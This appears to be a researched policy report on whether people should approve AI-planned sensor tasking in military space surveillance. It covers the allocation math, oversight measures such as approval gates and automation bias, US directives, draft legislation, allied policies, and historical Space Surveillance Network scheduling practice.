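# Human Approval of AI-Planned Surveillance and Sensor Allocation in Defense

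## How machines plan surveillance and where people approve it

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military collection of information by sensors and people. The sensors include radars, telescopes, radio receivers, and cameras on aircraft and satellites. Space domain awareness is the part of ISR that involves detecting, tracking and characterizing objects in orbit and understanding what they are doing. An object's position alone is of limited use. In Aerospace America's *Space Force seeks more innovations to characterize space threats, general says* (2026), Brigadier General Nick Hague of the US Space Force says the service also has to know what a satellite is doing, who owns it and what threat its maneuvers pose.

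Sensor allocation, which engineers mostly call sensor tasking, is the assignment of a sensor to a target or area for a particular time. Software does a growing share of it. A planner is software that proposes or issues sensor allocations, whether by fixed rules, optimization or machine learning. An approval gate is a step where a person must accept the planner's proposal before it goes ahead. It is hard to establish whether that acceptance amounts to oversight, and whether it still works when the number of allocations grows. Most studies of people approving machine-made plans concern which unmanned vehicle to send or which target to strike, and few concern where to point a telescope.

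### More targets than sensor time

The US military unit that keeps the orbital catalog tracks nearly 50,000 human-made objects, according to *Inside the Space Force mission to track satellites and potential threats* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025). *Review of sensor tasking methods in Space Situational Awareness* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2024) lists just over 30 ground-based radars and telescopes and six satellites in the US network. That is about 1,400 objects per sensor. The ratio is crude because some radars can follow many objects at once, but telescopes have narrow fields of view, and most of those on the ground work only at night, in clear weather, and on sunlit objects.

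Joint Commercial Operations, a US military cell, supplements the military network by directing privately owned sensors toward satellites of concern. Its *JCO Mission Gaps* (2025) reports that the cell collects 5% of what it needs on high-interest objects in low orbit. In geostationary orbit, where satellites keep pace with the turning Earth, daylight prevents its telescopes from observing for 8 to 12 hours a day, and coverage of high-interest objects is 50 to 67%.

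Satellite surveillance has the same shortage. *Oversight*, a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to use satellites to keep constant custody of up to 1,000 targets. Custody means knowing where a target is, accurately enough for the mission, without losing it between observations. DARPA says current practice cannot handle that many targets, partly because it relies on individual human operators, and wants the operator "overseeing at an aggregate level".

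### The allocation problem

The problem has a standard mathematical shape. Leiva-Vélez, Quiros and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, set it out for space surveillance, and with small changes it fits aircraft and imaging satellites too. There are *M* sensors, numbered *j*; *N* targets, numbered *i*; and a run of time slots, numbered *k*. In each slot every sensor watches one target or stays idle. Let *x*(*i, j, k*) be 1 if sensor *j* watches target *i* in slot *k*, and 0 otherwise. Let *m*(*i, j, k*) be 1 if that observation is possible and permitted, and 0 if the target is below the horizon, out of range or off limits. If each pairing has a value *v*(*i, j, k*), a simple planner looks for the choices that

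maximize the sum, over all *i*, *j* and *k*, of *v*(*i, j, k*) × *x*(*i, j, k*)

under two constraints: *x* can be 1 only where *m* is 1, and for any one sensor in any one slot the *x*'s add up to 1 at most.

Because of the second constraint, every assignment displaces another unless the sensor would otherwise have stood idle. Spending ten minutes of telescope time on one object means giving up the most valuable other use of those ten minutes.

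The value of a look depends on when somebody last looked and on what the other sensors are doing, but the formula treats it as a fixed number. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues therefore have their planner reduce the uncertainty of the whole catalog over a period of time, with an optional penalty for things such as turning the sensor. They warn that a planner that always picks the best target at the moment may leave hard-to-see or fast-drifting objects poorly maintained. Xue and colleagues note that searching for unknown objects also competes with keeping accurate orbits for known ones. No algorithm settles how to weigh the two, so a person chose the weights at some point, either knowingly or by leaving a default in place.

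The other difficulty is the size of the problem. Before any constraint applies, *M* sensors and *N* targets allow (*N* + 1)^*M* joint assignments in a single slot. Two sensors and three targets give 16, while 30 sensors and 1,000 targets give about 10^90. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, note that finding the best schedule for a whole network is NP-hard, so in practice planners settle for good schedules. A person at an approval gate may be able to tell whether the planner is using a wrong fact or priority, but cannot tell by inspection whether a better schedule exists.

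### Three targets and two telescopes

The numbers in this small example are invented, but Joint Commercial Operations wants software to handle this kind of situation. A maneuver alert should trigger new requests to suitable sensors, and the planner should then rearrange the existing plan to limit the loss.

Satellite A is a foreign satellite of high interest. Satellite B is another, which has been drifting toward an allied spacecraft. Object C is an old rocket body. Each telescope has one available slot, and a second look at the same object in that slot adds nothing.

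| Value of watching | A before the alert | A after the alert | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope 1 | 2 | 9 | 6 | not visible |
| Telescope 2 | not visible | not visible | 5 | 4 |

Before the alert, the best plan assigns Telescope 1 to B and Telescope 2 to C, for a total of 10. Then satellite A fires its thrusters. The best plan now assigns Telescope 1 to A and Telescope 2 to B, for a total of 14. This leaves C unobserved, even though Telescope 2, which had been assigned to C, cannot see A.

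The operator's screen could show this as two lines, one moving Telescope 1 from B to A and one moving Telescope 2 from C to B, with buttons to accept or reject. The screen wouldn't show that C has been dropped, so the operator would have to notice that themselves.

To judge the proposal, the operator first needs to know whether the maneuver was unusual. Satellites make small routine burns to hold their position. If this maneuver was routine and A is really worth less than 5, the old plan was better. Joint Commercial Operations wants software that compares each maneuver with the satellite's "pattern of life", a record of its usual behavior, and gives a confidence figure with the result. In mid-2025 it had little or no work under way to provide such software.

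Uncertainty about an object's position grows between observations, and once it exceeds the telescope's field of view, the telescope may miss the object on its next look. Suppose nobody has seen C for three nights and cloud is forecast for tomorrow, so its value should be 6. Keeping Telescope 2 on C now gives 15, so B is the object to drop. The same document calls for a display of how position uncertainty will grow and when it will cross a limit set by the operator, along with cloud forecasts and the hours when each sensor can see each object. A planner's transparency is how much of its reasoning, inputs and expected results reaches the operator.

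Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed Space Force operators about MACHINA, a prototype telescope planner. The operators said that a person may know of relevant political events or a change in the commander's intent that the software has no information about.

### How a bad allocation does harm

The most obvious harm is lost custody of objects. In Breaking Defense's *Beyond ‘potpourri’ of sensors* (2025), General Chance Saltzman, as chief of the US Space Force, complained about catalog entries that were several days old and a "lost list" that the service manages when it should be eliminating it. Losses also lead to more losses, because searching for a missing object takes sensor time that other objects needed.

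Losing custody of an object leads to a missed warning if the object was doing something threatening. A high-interest satellite's maneuver may put it on course to intercept a US or allied spacecraft, and Joint Commercial Operations is responsible for warning the defenders early enough for them to react. A failed observation that neither weather nor visibility explains can be a sign that the object has moved a long way. Adversaries also conceal and deceive. In the example, A's owner could have maneuvered it to draw telescopes away from something else, in which case the planner did what the owner wanted.

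Whether an observation is provocative or unauthorized depends heavily on the kind of sensor. A telescope collects light without emitting a signal. A radar or a laser sends out energy that the target may detect, and an aircraft flying along a border or an inspection satellite approaching its subject is openly visible. A paper on artificial intelligence in space operations from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, recommends that the Space Force define boundaries for autonomy in orbit. In the symbols above, such a prohibition belongs in *m*. If nobody has entered it there, the planner will propose the prohibited observation whenever it scores well enough, and the approval gate is the last place to stop it.

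The fourth harm has the furthest-reaching effects. One operator told Fitzgerald and colleagues that the system then in use "would be fooled if two objects changed places during an observation gap". The two objects' identities would then be swapped in every product built on the catalog. Targeting systems draw on sensor data in the same way. The Space Review describes a Pentagon system that merges data from many sources, tracks targets and recommends available weapons, and has cut the time from sensor to weapon from hours to minutes. The person who picks the target may not know that there was a gap in the observations, or that somebody approved it.

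Except for provocation, these harms come from omission and delay. A wrongly approved strike does immediate, visible damage, whereas a wrongly approved telescope schedule may do none, or may do it a week later somewhere else. Evidence from strike decisions therefore applies only partly to sensor allocation. It can show how people respond to a machine's proposal, but a sensor operator usually has less at stake in each decision and is much less likely to find out that it was wrong.

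### Five places for a person

Approving plans is one of several jobs a person can have when software plans surveillance. The earliest is setting priorities, before any plan exists. A person might assign an unexplained maneuver a priority of 9 and a rocket body a 4, enter the prohibitions, and leave the rest to the software.

Approving each allocation separately can produce a poor plan, even though it seems to give the operator the tightest control, because some moves are only good together. In the example, if the operator rejects moving Telescope 1 to A but accepts moving Telescope 2 to B, both telescopes end up on B. Each decision may look sensible by itself, but the total falls to 6, well below that of the plan running before the alert.

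Approving a whole schedule keeps such trade-offs intact, but someone has to read a long document. It also works only if the system produces a schedule. In the design that Leiva-Vélez and colleagues tested in simulation with up to 20,000 objects, a separate software agent runs each sensor and picks one target at a time from a local view. Since this design produces no plan for the night, a person could instead approve the next step or the trained policy as a whole.

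With a veto window, the plan goes ahead unless a person stops it within a set time. Human-factors engineers call this management by exception, and they call an approval gate, where the plan waits for a yes, management by consent. When the operator is busy elsewhere, an approval gate halts everything, including the urgent look at A, while a veto window lets everything through.

The last stage is review afterwards, which cannot give back the lost slot on C but can correct the value that caused the loss. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses a coarser division into oversight at design time, at run time and at inspection time, in which approving allocations, approving schedules and holding a veto all count as run time. The finer division is worth keeping because these jobs differ so much that a finding about people who approve single proposals is weak evidence about people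 who hold a veto over a hundred. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made the general point that automation changes what people do and does not simply take work away from them.

### When approval counts as oversight

Approval counts as real oversight if the person has the information, time, skill and authority to reject a bad plan, and actually rejects bad plans more often than good ones.

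The first half is close to the conditions that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. The overseer must have power over the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (which fatigue or boredom can take away) and the intention to do the job properly. The paper adds that "pseudo-options" do not count. A reject button would be a pseudo-option if the planner kept resubmitting the same plan until somebody accepted it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the error itself must be detectable. Even a diligent operator cannot object to the neglect of C if the screen shows neither C nor the forecast.

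The second half is needed as well because a unit can meet the first on paper alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes regulators' choice between checklists, which are simple but may achieve nothing, and experiments with real overseers, which are expensive. The European Union's data protection supervisor calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 40 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, while the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask. Sterz and colleagues read the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators did catch a system's errors.

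Measuring the second half takes two numbers, the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. The hit rate is the share of correct proposals that the person accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong proposals that the person rejects, and it is the most direct measure of whether approval catches errors. Neither rate means much alone. For example, someone who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate but a correct rejection rate of zero. If a person rejects wrong proposals more often than correct ones, the two rates add up to more than 100%. This is the minimum to expect, since deciding by coin toss gives a total of 100% on average. Whether the errors caught outweigh the correct proposals rejected depends on how common wrong proposals are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

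Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, which psychologists study as the ability to tell a signal from noise. Experimenters use two statistics from signal detection theory, sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion (*c*). Sensitivity is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(1 − correct rejection rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It is zero for a person who cannot tell good proposals from bad. The criterion is minus one half of the sum of the same two terms, and a negative value shows a tendency to agree. A person with a hit rate of 90% and a correct rejection rate of 70% has a *d′* of about 1.8 and a *c* of about −0.4, which means they are fairly discerning and tend to approve proposals.

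Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It lowers the correct rejection rate because people accept advice that is wrong. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, cite an older definition in which the advice becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better, which lowers the hit rate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Their subjects were choosing between forecasts, a very different setting from an operations floor, but an operator who has watched a planner waste a clear night may well react the same way.

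All these measures require knowing which proposals were wrong. In the laboratory study *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) designed each mission so that one unmanned vehicle was the better choice, and told participants after every decision whether they had picked it. Sensor allocation has no such predetermined right answer. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that no single metric captures the best schedule for space surveillance, and the neglect of C may be discovered days later or never. The workable definition of a bad plan is one that an informed person, using only what was knowable at the time, would have replaced with a better available plan. To measure its correct rejection rate, a unit would have to mix deliberately flawed plans with the real ones, or replay past nights whose outcomes are known.

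## What military doctrine and law require of human judgment

A law, a departmental policy or a local commander can require a unit to have a person approve the AI's plans. Directive 3000.09, the American text most often cited on the subject, covers weapons and does not require anyone to approve a sensor allocation. Broader texts on military AI do apply to planning systems, but the measures they call for are training, testing, a responsible person and a way to correct the system or switch it off.

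### Judgment over the use of force

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In the directive, selecting a target means singling it out for attack, which is narrower than the usage in surveillance, where a target is anything a sensor observes.

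The "appropriate" level of human judgment has no fixed measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level of judgment changes with the environment. A commander can meet the standard by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without constantly controlling it.

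The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover ground telescopes, surveillance radars, imaging satellites, or software that only schedules them. It also does not cover an unarmed inspection satellite, even when the satellite approaches a foreign spacecraft whose owner regards the approach as a threat.

The boundary is less clear when a sensor and a weapon share an airframe, because an armed drone is still a weapon system even if it spends most of its flight filming. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous system allows software to acquire, track and identify potential targets and bring them to the operator's attention, provided the operator still chooses which ones to engage. Planning software may therefore decide where the camera points, even on an armed drone. Semi-autonomous systems are also exempt from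 the senior review, which requires three high-ranking officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding.

Another exemption from that review covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack by missiles and other objects. Such a system can fire without prior approval while a person watches and can intervene, which is closer to a veto window than to an approval gate. Since the directive does not require approval of every shot, it is hard to read it as requiring approval of every observation.

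Some people read the directive as applying beyond weapons. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes it as mandating human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems, but the 2023 text contains no such mandate. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive is now at the center of a debate in Washington over guardrails for military AI, which makes loose readings matter more.

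### A rule under revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the 2023 text and ordered a review every year after that. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece published the week of the deadline, argued that building human control into the systems mattered more than polishing definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and an update could change both the scope and the wording of the text.

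The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it also orders faster adoption in general. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, worried about the faster adoption. He asked what would reduce the risk if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over force (Gallego, 2026).

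According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop its action and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would not necessarily explain earlier decisions about where to point a camera. The draft would also set up a repository for failures and near misses, and it would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

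The House committee's draft comes closer to covering sensor allocation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the draft would require guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Its examples include operational planning and target development. That language could cover a planner that sends drones to gather information on a suspected missile site, but probably not one that updates the orbits of old rocket bodies. The guidelines could call for either approval in advance or review afterwards.

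Neither draft had become law by October 22, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include such provisions. Congress has enacted a narrower requirement. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, records a new section of the US Code that requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress of any waiver under 3000.09 within 30 days, including the reason for it, the system it covers and how long it will last. The law requires the department to report exceptions to 3000.09, but the directive itself is still a policy that the department can rewrite.

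### Who decides what a sensor looks at

Military rules on how people direct sensors are much older than the debate over autonomous weapons. They are part of collection management, the staff work of turning questions into observations. American joint doctrine, in Joint Publication 2-0, *Joint Intelligence*, and related publications, divides this work into two jobs. Collection requirements management determines what the force needs to find out and in what order. The choice of sensor, along with scheduling and control of the collection, falls under collection operations management.

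Suppose a commander wants to know whether satellite B, from the previous section's example, will approach an allied spacecraft. An analyst turns the question into a request. A collection manager on the intelligence staff validates the request by checking that the need is genuine, that nobody already has the answer and that some sensor could obtain it. The manager then ranks it against other requests according to the commander's priorities. If the command controls a suitable telescope, its operations staff or the unit that runs the telescope receives the task. If the telescope belongs to another command or a national agency, the manager passes the request on, and the owner decides whether it takes priority over their own work.

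At each of these steps, people exercise authority over the requirement. A single validated requirement, such as keeping custody of B for two weeks, can produce hundreds of observations. Doctrine assigns the scheduling of those observations to an office, but this does not imply that a person there must choose or accept each one. A commander can exercise authority through standing guidance that software applies. A planner that converts ranked requirements into pointing times takes over part of collection operations management but does not change who validates and ranks the requirements.

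The division is harder to maintain when something unexpected happens. In the example, the alert about satellite A left object C unobserved. If the same commander had asked for all three, this was only scheduling. If C was another command's requirement, the planner also ranked one command's need above another's, a decision that doctrine reserves for whoever has authority over both. There is therefore a good case for an approval gate in collection management for changes that override someone else's priority, but it does not extend to the thousands of other changes.

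The Space Force's doctrine publication *Space Domain Awareness* (2023) defines such awareness as the timely, usable understanding of the space environment that forces need to plan and carry out operations. A commander can use this definition to judge the observations as a whole, but it does not specify how a crew should approve them. The Space Force supplies the sensors and crews, while US Space Command, the joint command for operations in orbit, uses them and has its own priorities for what they watch. Space operators have told interviewers that they, too, want to keep setting priorities themselves.

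Joint doctrine is authoritative, but a commander may depart from it when circumstances require. Letting an AI planner run without a human approval step would not by itself violate collection doctrine, as long as someone with the proper authority had validated and ranked the collection requirements.

### Principles that reach the planner

In February 2020, the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for all Pentagon uses of AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense repeats them in Directive 3000.09. Under the first principle, personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they deploy and use. This wording resembles the rule for weapons but omits "over the use of force", so it can apply to a telescope planner.

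It is hard to derive an approval gate from the call for judgment and care, though, because an officer can exercise both by testing a planner for a month, setting its weights and reading the results every morning. The traceable principle is more demanding than it looks. Relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods and data sources, so somebody should be able to find out why C lost its slot. A good log would be enough, even if nobody read it until the next day. The governable principle calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A switch that turns off the whole planner would meet the second requirement without giving anyone a say over a particular allocation.

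In January 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, describes them as an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. The emphasis on speed still allows human approval, but it makes the extra step harder to justify, especially where no written rule requires it.

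The June memorandum has a broader scope, covering intelligence agencies as well as the military. The White House wants every AI technology they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum borrows its definition of AI from a statute that covers machine-based systems making predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people. That includes many planners, even some that do no machine learning. Controllable means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. For sensor allocation, this is probably the most relevant sentence in current American policy, and it describes supervision. An operator who watches the coverage figures and changes a priority when custody slips is monitoring outcomes and taking corrective action, even without approving any individual observation.

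The same memorandum rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its attached guidance, and ordered a replacement policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days. Any general American rule on approving non-weapon decisions would fit more naturally in that replacement than in 3000.09.

### What other governments have agreed

Many of the same ideas appear in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which the United States launched and more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. It covers military AI broadly, with examples that include weapons, payroll, and the collection and fusion of surveillance data. Under its training provision, personnel who use AI capabilities or approve their use should understand a system's capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments that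 fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

The declaration is not legally binding. It leaves each state to decide whether to require human approval, and calls only for approvers to be properly trained. It still goes further than the American directive on this point, because it addresses the risk that an approver may accept bad advice. Experiments are needed to establish whether training reduces automation bias, and a government could run the courses in good faith and see no change in its operators' correct rejection rate.

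A United Nations group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's 2025 draft text treats automation bias in the people who operate these weapons as something states should guard against. Progress has been slow partly because governments disagree about how to define the weapons, according to Just Security.

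In 2023 the convention's members asked the group to work out elements of an international instrument on autonomous weapons, "without prejudging its nature", and to report to their review conference in 2026. That wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. A treaty that required human control over every attack would affect surveillance only to the extent that negotiators chose to include the systems that find and track targets.

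An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, and Britain's differs slightly from the American one. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) is close to the American position on weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" and accepts that this can mean either live supervision or limits that people set in advance. But the ministry's general AI principles also require that people be able to exercise judgment over the outcomes of an AI-enabled system, with a level of control that varies by context. A later set of instructions, JSP 936, tells the armed forces how to apply the principles. A British telescope planner is therefore subject to a requirement for human judgment even when no force is involved. That requirement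 concerns outcomes, however, so a commander could meet it by setting priorities and reviewing coverage.

### From force to sensors

The directive's scope is clear, but some people argue that its reasoning should extend further. A person who approves a strike relies on a picture built from sensor data and can exercise little judgment over areas the sensors did not cover. Whoever allocated the sensors has therefore already shaped the decision.

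A case in Just Security illustrates the problem, though the article uses it to make a point about definitions. A brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for them individually. The commander's judgment concerned a formation that no longer exists. Suppose a planner had withdrawn the reconnaissance aircraft during those 20 minutes because another target scored higher. Withdrawing it would not have been a use of force, but the commander would have lost the chance to see that the order was out of date.

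The law of war gives this argument some support. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. If one more pass by an available drone would settle whether a building is a barracks or a school, the commander may be legally required to request it. However, this duty applies only to a particular attack and the people planning it, and a drone sent automatically by an AI planner would satisfy it as well as one sent with a person's approval.

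*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the broadest proposal. It argues that the software which fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, because the lethal decision now happens there. The paper offers two tests for what the directive should cover. The first includes any software agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without a further human decision, which excludes a planner that only points cameras. The second includes any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That may well include a camera planner, but also the software that forecasts the weather or sends fuel to the airfield, so the first test is more workable. Even if the directive did cover the planner, CSIS would not want a person approving each of its choices, since it also argues that human operators cannot keep up with the volume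 of data or the pace of decisions.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, raises a different worry in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work. Planning software removes those checks, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. This concern applies to sensors at least as much as to strikes. When five people built a collection plan by hand, one of them might have remembered that C was overdue for a look, even though no regulation required it. A single approver reviewing the finished plan replaces only some of those checks.

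The plainest argument against extending the rule to surveillance is that rules on force are strict because force injures people, and watching them does not. Waiting for approval can also mean losing observations. A telescope may miss the only clear hour of the night, and a drone holding its position while somebody reads a screen may lose the vehicle it was following. Missing those observations can make a later strike decision worse, so an approval requirement meant to protect human judgment over force can also damage it.

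This reasoning would also extend human approval further than its supporters want. A strike decision depends on maps, maintenance, translation and working radios, and nobody proposes that a weapons directive require a person to approve each step of those. But the dependence does imply that the person deciding on force should know how good the information is. The Department of Defense already requires weapon systems to have appropriate data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit. Under a sensible reading of that requirement, the commander in the tank formation case, who most needs the information, would be shown before the launch how old the last observation was and that the aircraft had left. This would take no sensor time.

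Approval makes more sense for an intermediate class of allocations, those that support a strike already in preparation. These observations are closely tied to the use of force, losing one can matter a great deal, and the decisions are few enough for a person to consider. Routine upkeep of an orbital catalog is so remote from any use of force that human judgment over force is the wrong reason to require approval. A unit that wants approval there needs a reason specific to surveillance, such as the risk of provoking someone or losing track of an important object.

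### Law, policy and the unit's own procedure

Legal duties are the hardest to avoid and the least specific about planners. The law of war can require a commander to look before attacking. American surveillance law can forbid collecting certain information, particularly about people in the United States, or require authorization to collect it. Such an authorization covers a person, a place or a purpose, and does not normally cover each movement of a camera. In the previous section's formula, it would determine which pairings are permitted.

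Most of the rules on human judgment are policy rather than law. A directive that calls for "human judgment" sets out what the department currently requires of itself, but a defense secretary can revise it and officials can waive parts of it. NSPM-11 ends with the usual clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court. Policy still has force inside the department, where ignoring it can end a program or a career.

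Local procedure is often stricter than doctrine or law. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission on their own. The company has marketed them with an operator who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has found a potential target, the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. The maker and the users have chosen to run a weapon that could act autonomously as a semi-autonomous one. A space surveillance squadron can likewise require a signature on every schedule its planning software produces, perhaps because the crew is new or the software has recently had problems. It can also drop the requirement later without any change to a public document.

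The texts are therefore weak evidence of what happens on an operations floor. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 or which weapons it has reviewed under it. If outsiders cannot tell how the best-known directive on military autonomy is applied, they can hardly infer from a doctrine manual how long a telescope operator looks at a proposed schedule. The directive requires realistic system tests and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. It sets no minimum correct rejection rate, so a system could pass every required review even if its operator approves everything.

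## How space surveillance is scheduled and what its operators want to approve

The military automated much of its space surveillance scheduling long before anyone proposed learned planners. U.S. Strategic Command's *Space Surveillance Operations* (2004), a partly declassified directive, describes how people and software divided the work in the Space Surveillance Network, the radars, telescopes and satellites that supply the orbital catalog. The directive directly concerns sensor allocation, but it is evidence only of past practice because the organizations and software have since changed.

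### A list with five grades

A control center tasked the whole network so that the sensors would spread their observations over all the objects in orbit, not just those each site considered most important. The center limited how much data it collected on each object. An active satellite of high interest might need an observation every hour or two, while a dead satellite or a piece of debris might need one a day.

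Every object had a category, which set its priority. Most tasks also had a suffix, which set how much data to collect. Suffix A meant that a telescope should take as many observations as it could, up to 50 in a session. Suffix K meant one pass a day and five observations.

| Category | Typical objects | Who settled a conflict within the category | Time allowed to send data on low orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
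| 1 | New foreign launches, maneuvering satellites, objects about to reenter | Fixed rules for some cases, otherwise the control center | 5 minutes |
| 2 | High-interest satellites, domestic launches, objects starting to reenter | Fixed rules, then the control center if necessary | 1 hour |
| 3 to 5 | Rocket bodies, debris, dead satellites | The sensor site | 8 hours |

A program called AUTOTASKER assigned the routine categories, 3 to 5. An object's category rose as its orbital data grew older or less accurate. In the first section's example, an operator had to notice that nobody had seen the rocket body C for three nights. Under this rule, C would have moved up the list automatically.

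Once a day the center sent each sensor its list for the following day. According to *SSA Sensor Tasking for Improved Orbit Determination and Use of Ground Assets*, the list gave the objects in order of priority and the number of tracks wanted for each, but no observation times, so each site worked out its own timeline without central coordination. Some sites automated that step too. *Autonomy Architecture for a Raven-Class Telescope with Space Situational Awareness Applications* (Coder and Holzinger, 2013) describes a small telescope built from off-the-shelf parts that could start up at twilight, stop in bad weather and turn a set of tasks into an observing schedule.

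Under this arrangement, as Coder and Holzinger explain, the center knew how uncertain each orbit was but had limited knowledge of what each sensor could do, while the sites knew their sensors but had limited knowledge of the orbits' uncertainty. A person approving either the central list or a site's timeline could not have judged the whole allocation, because the list gave targets without times and the timeline gave times without showing how important each observation was to the catalog.

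### Where people made the decisions

Under the directive's declassified tracking rules, people decided the exceptions. If a site could not follow two category 1 objects at once and had no rule for that pair, it called the control center. The center could change a site's tasking by voice at any time, and the change lasted until the next daily message or until the center canceled it. When an object went missing, the center designed a search and its crew commander decided the search's urgency.

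Only requests from outside agencies needed advance approval. The appropriate military authority had to approve any special support they wanted from a surveillance site, and the control center could recall the sensor partway through. Sites also had to report any tasking that reached them through unauthorized channels. The approval was meant to settle who had the right to use the sensor, not to check a planner's calculations.

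The published procedure did not require anyone to review or accept the daily list before it was used, though crews may well have looked it over and local checklists may have required them to. Supervision came afterwards, when each site reported weekly how much of its assigned tracking it had carried out and the center compiled the results. Requiring approval of every allocation would therefore add a new control rather than preserve traditional human oversight.

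Commercial sensors now work in a similar way. Joint Commercial Operations, the cell that directs privately owned sensors, sends companies a ranked list of high-interest objects. People add objects to the list and rank them using public information and the satellites' behavior. In *Passive RF Sensor Provider*, the cell's terms for companies that listen for satellites' radio signals, the ranks run from 0 (most important) to 5 (least important). The companies then schedule their own sensors, and nothing optimizes the allocations across the network.

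Joint Commercial Operations' *Radar Sensor Provider* (2025) requires a company to pass on a changed list within 10 minutes when its operators are on duty. Outside duty hours, the company can wait until two hours into the next shift. The cell's stated goal is to remove the delay of waiting for operators by having software pass on changes within 10 minutes at any hour.

### How much there is to schedule

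The 18th Space Defense Squadron commands and controls the surveillance network, according to the U.S. Space Force's *18th Space Defense Squadron* page. U.S. Space Forces - Space (2026) still gives the official count as nearly 50,000 objects, but CelesTrak's *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)*, a public catalog, listed 32,337 tracked objects on November 15, 2026, slightly more than half of them active satellites. It also listed 2,056 lost objects, nearly all debris. Much of the difference between the official count and CelesTrak's probably comes from provisional objects that military analysts follow, which CelesTrak leaves out of its main catalog.

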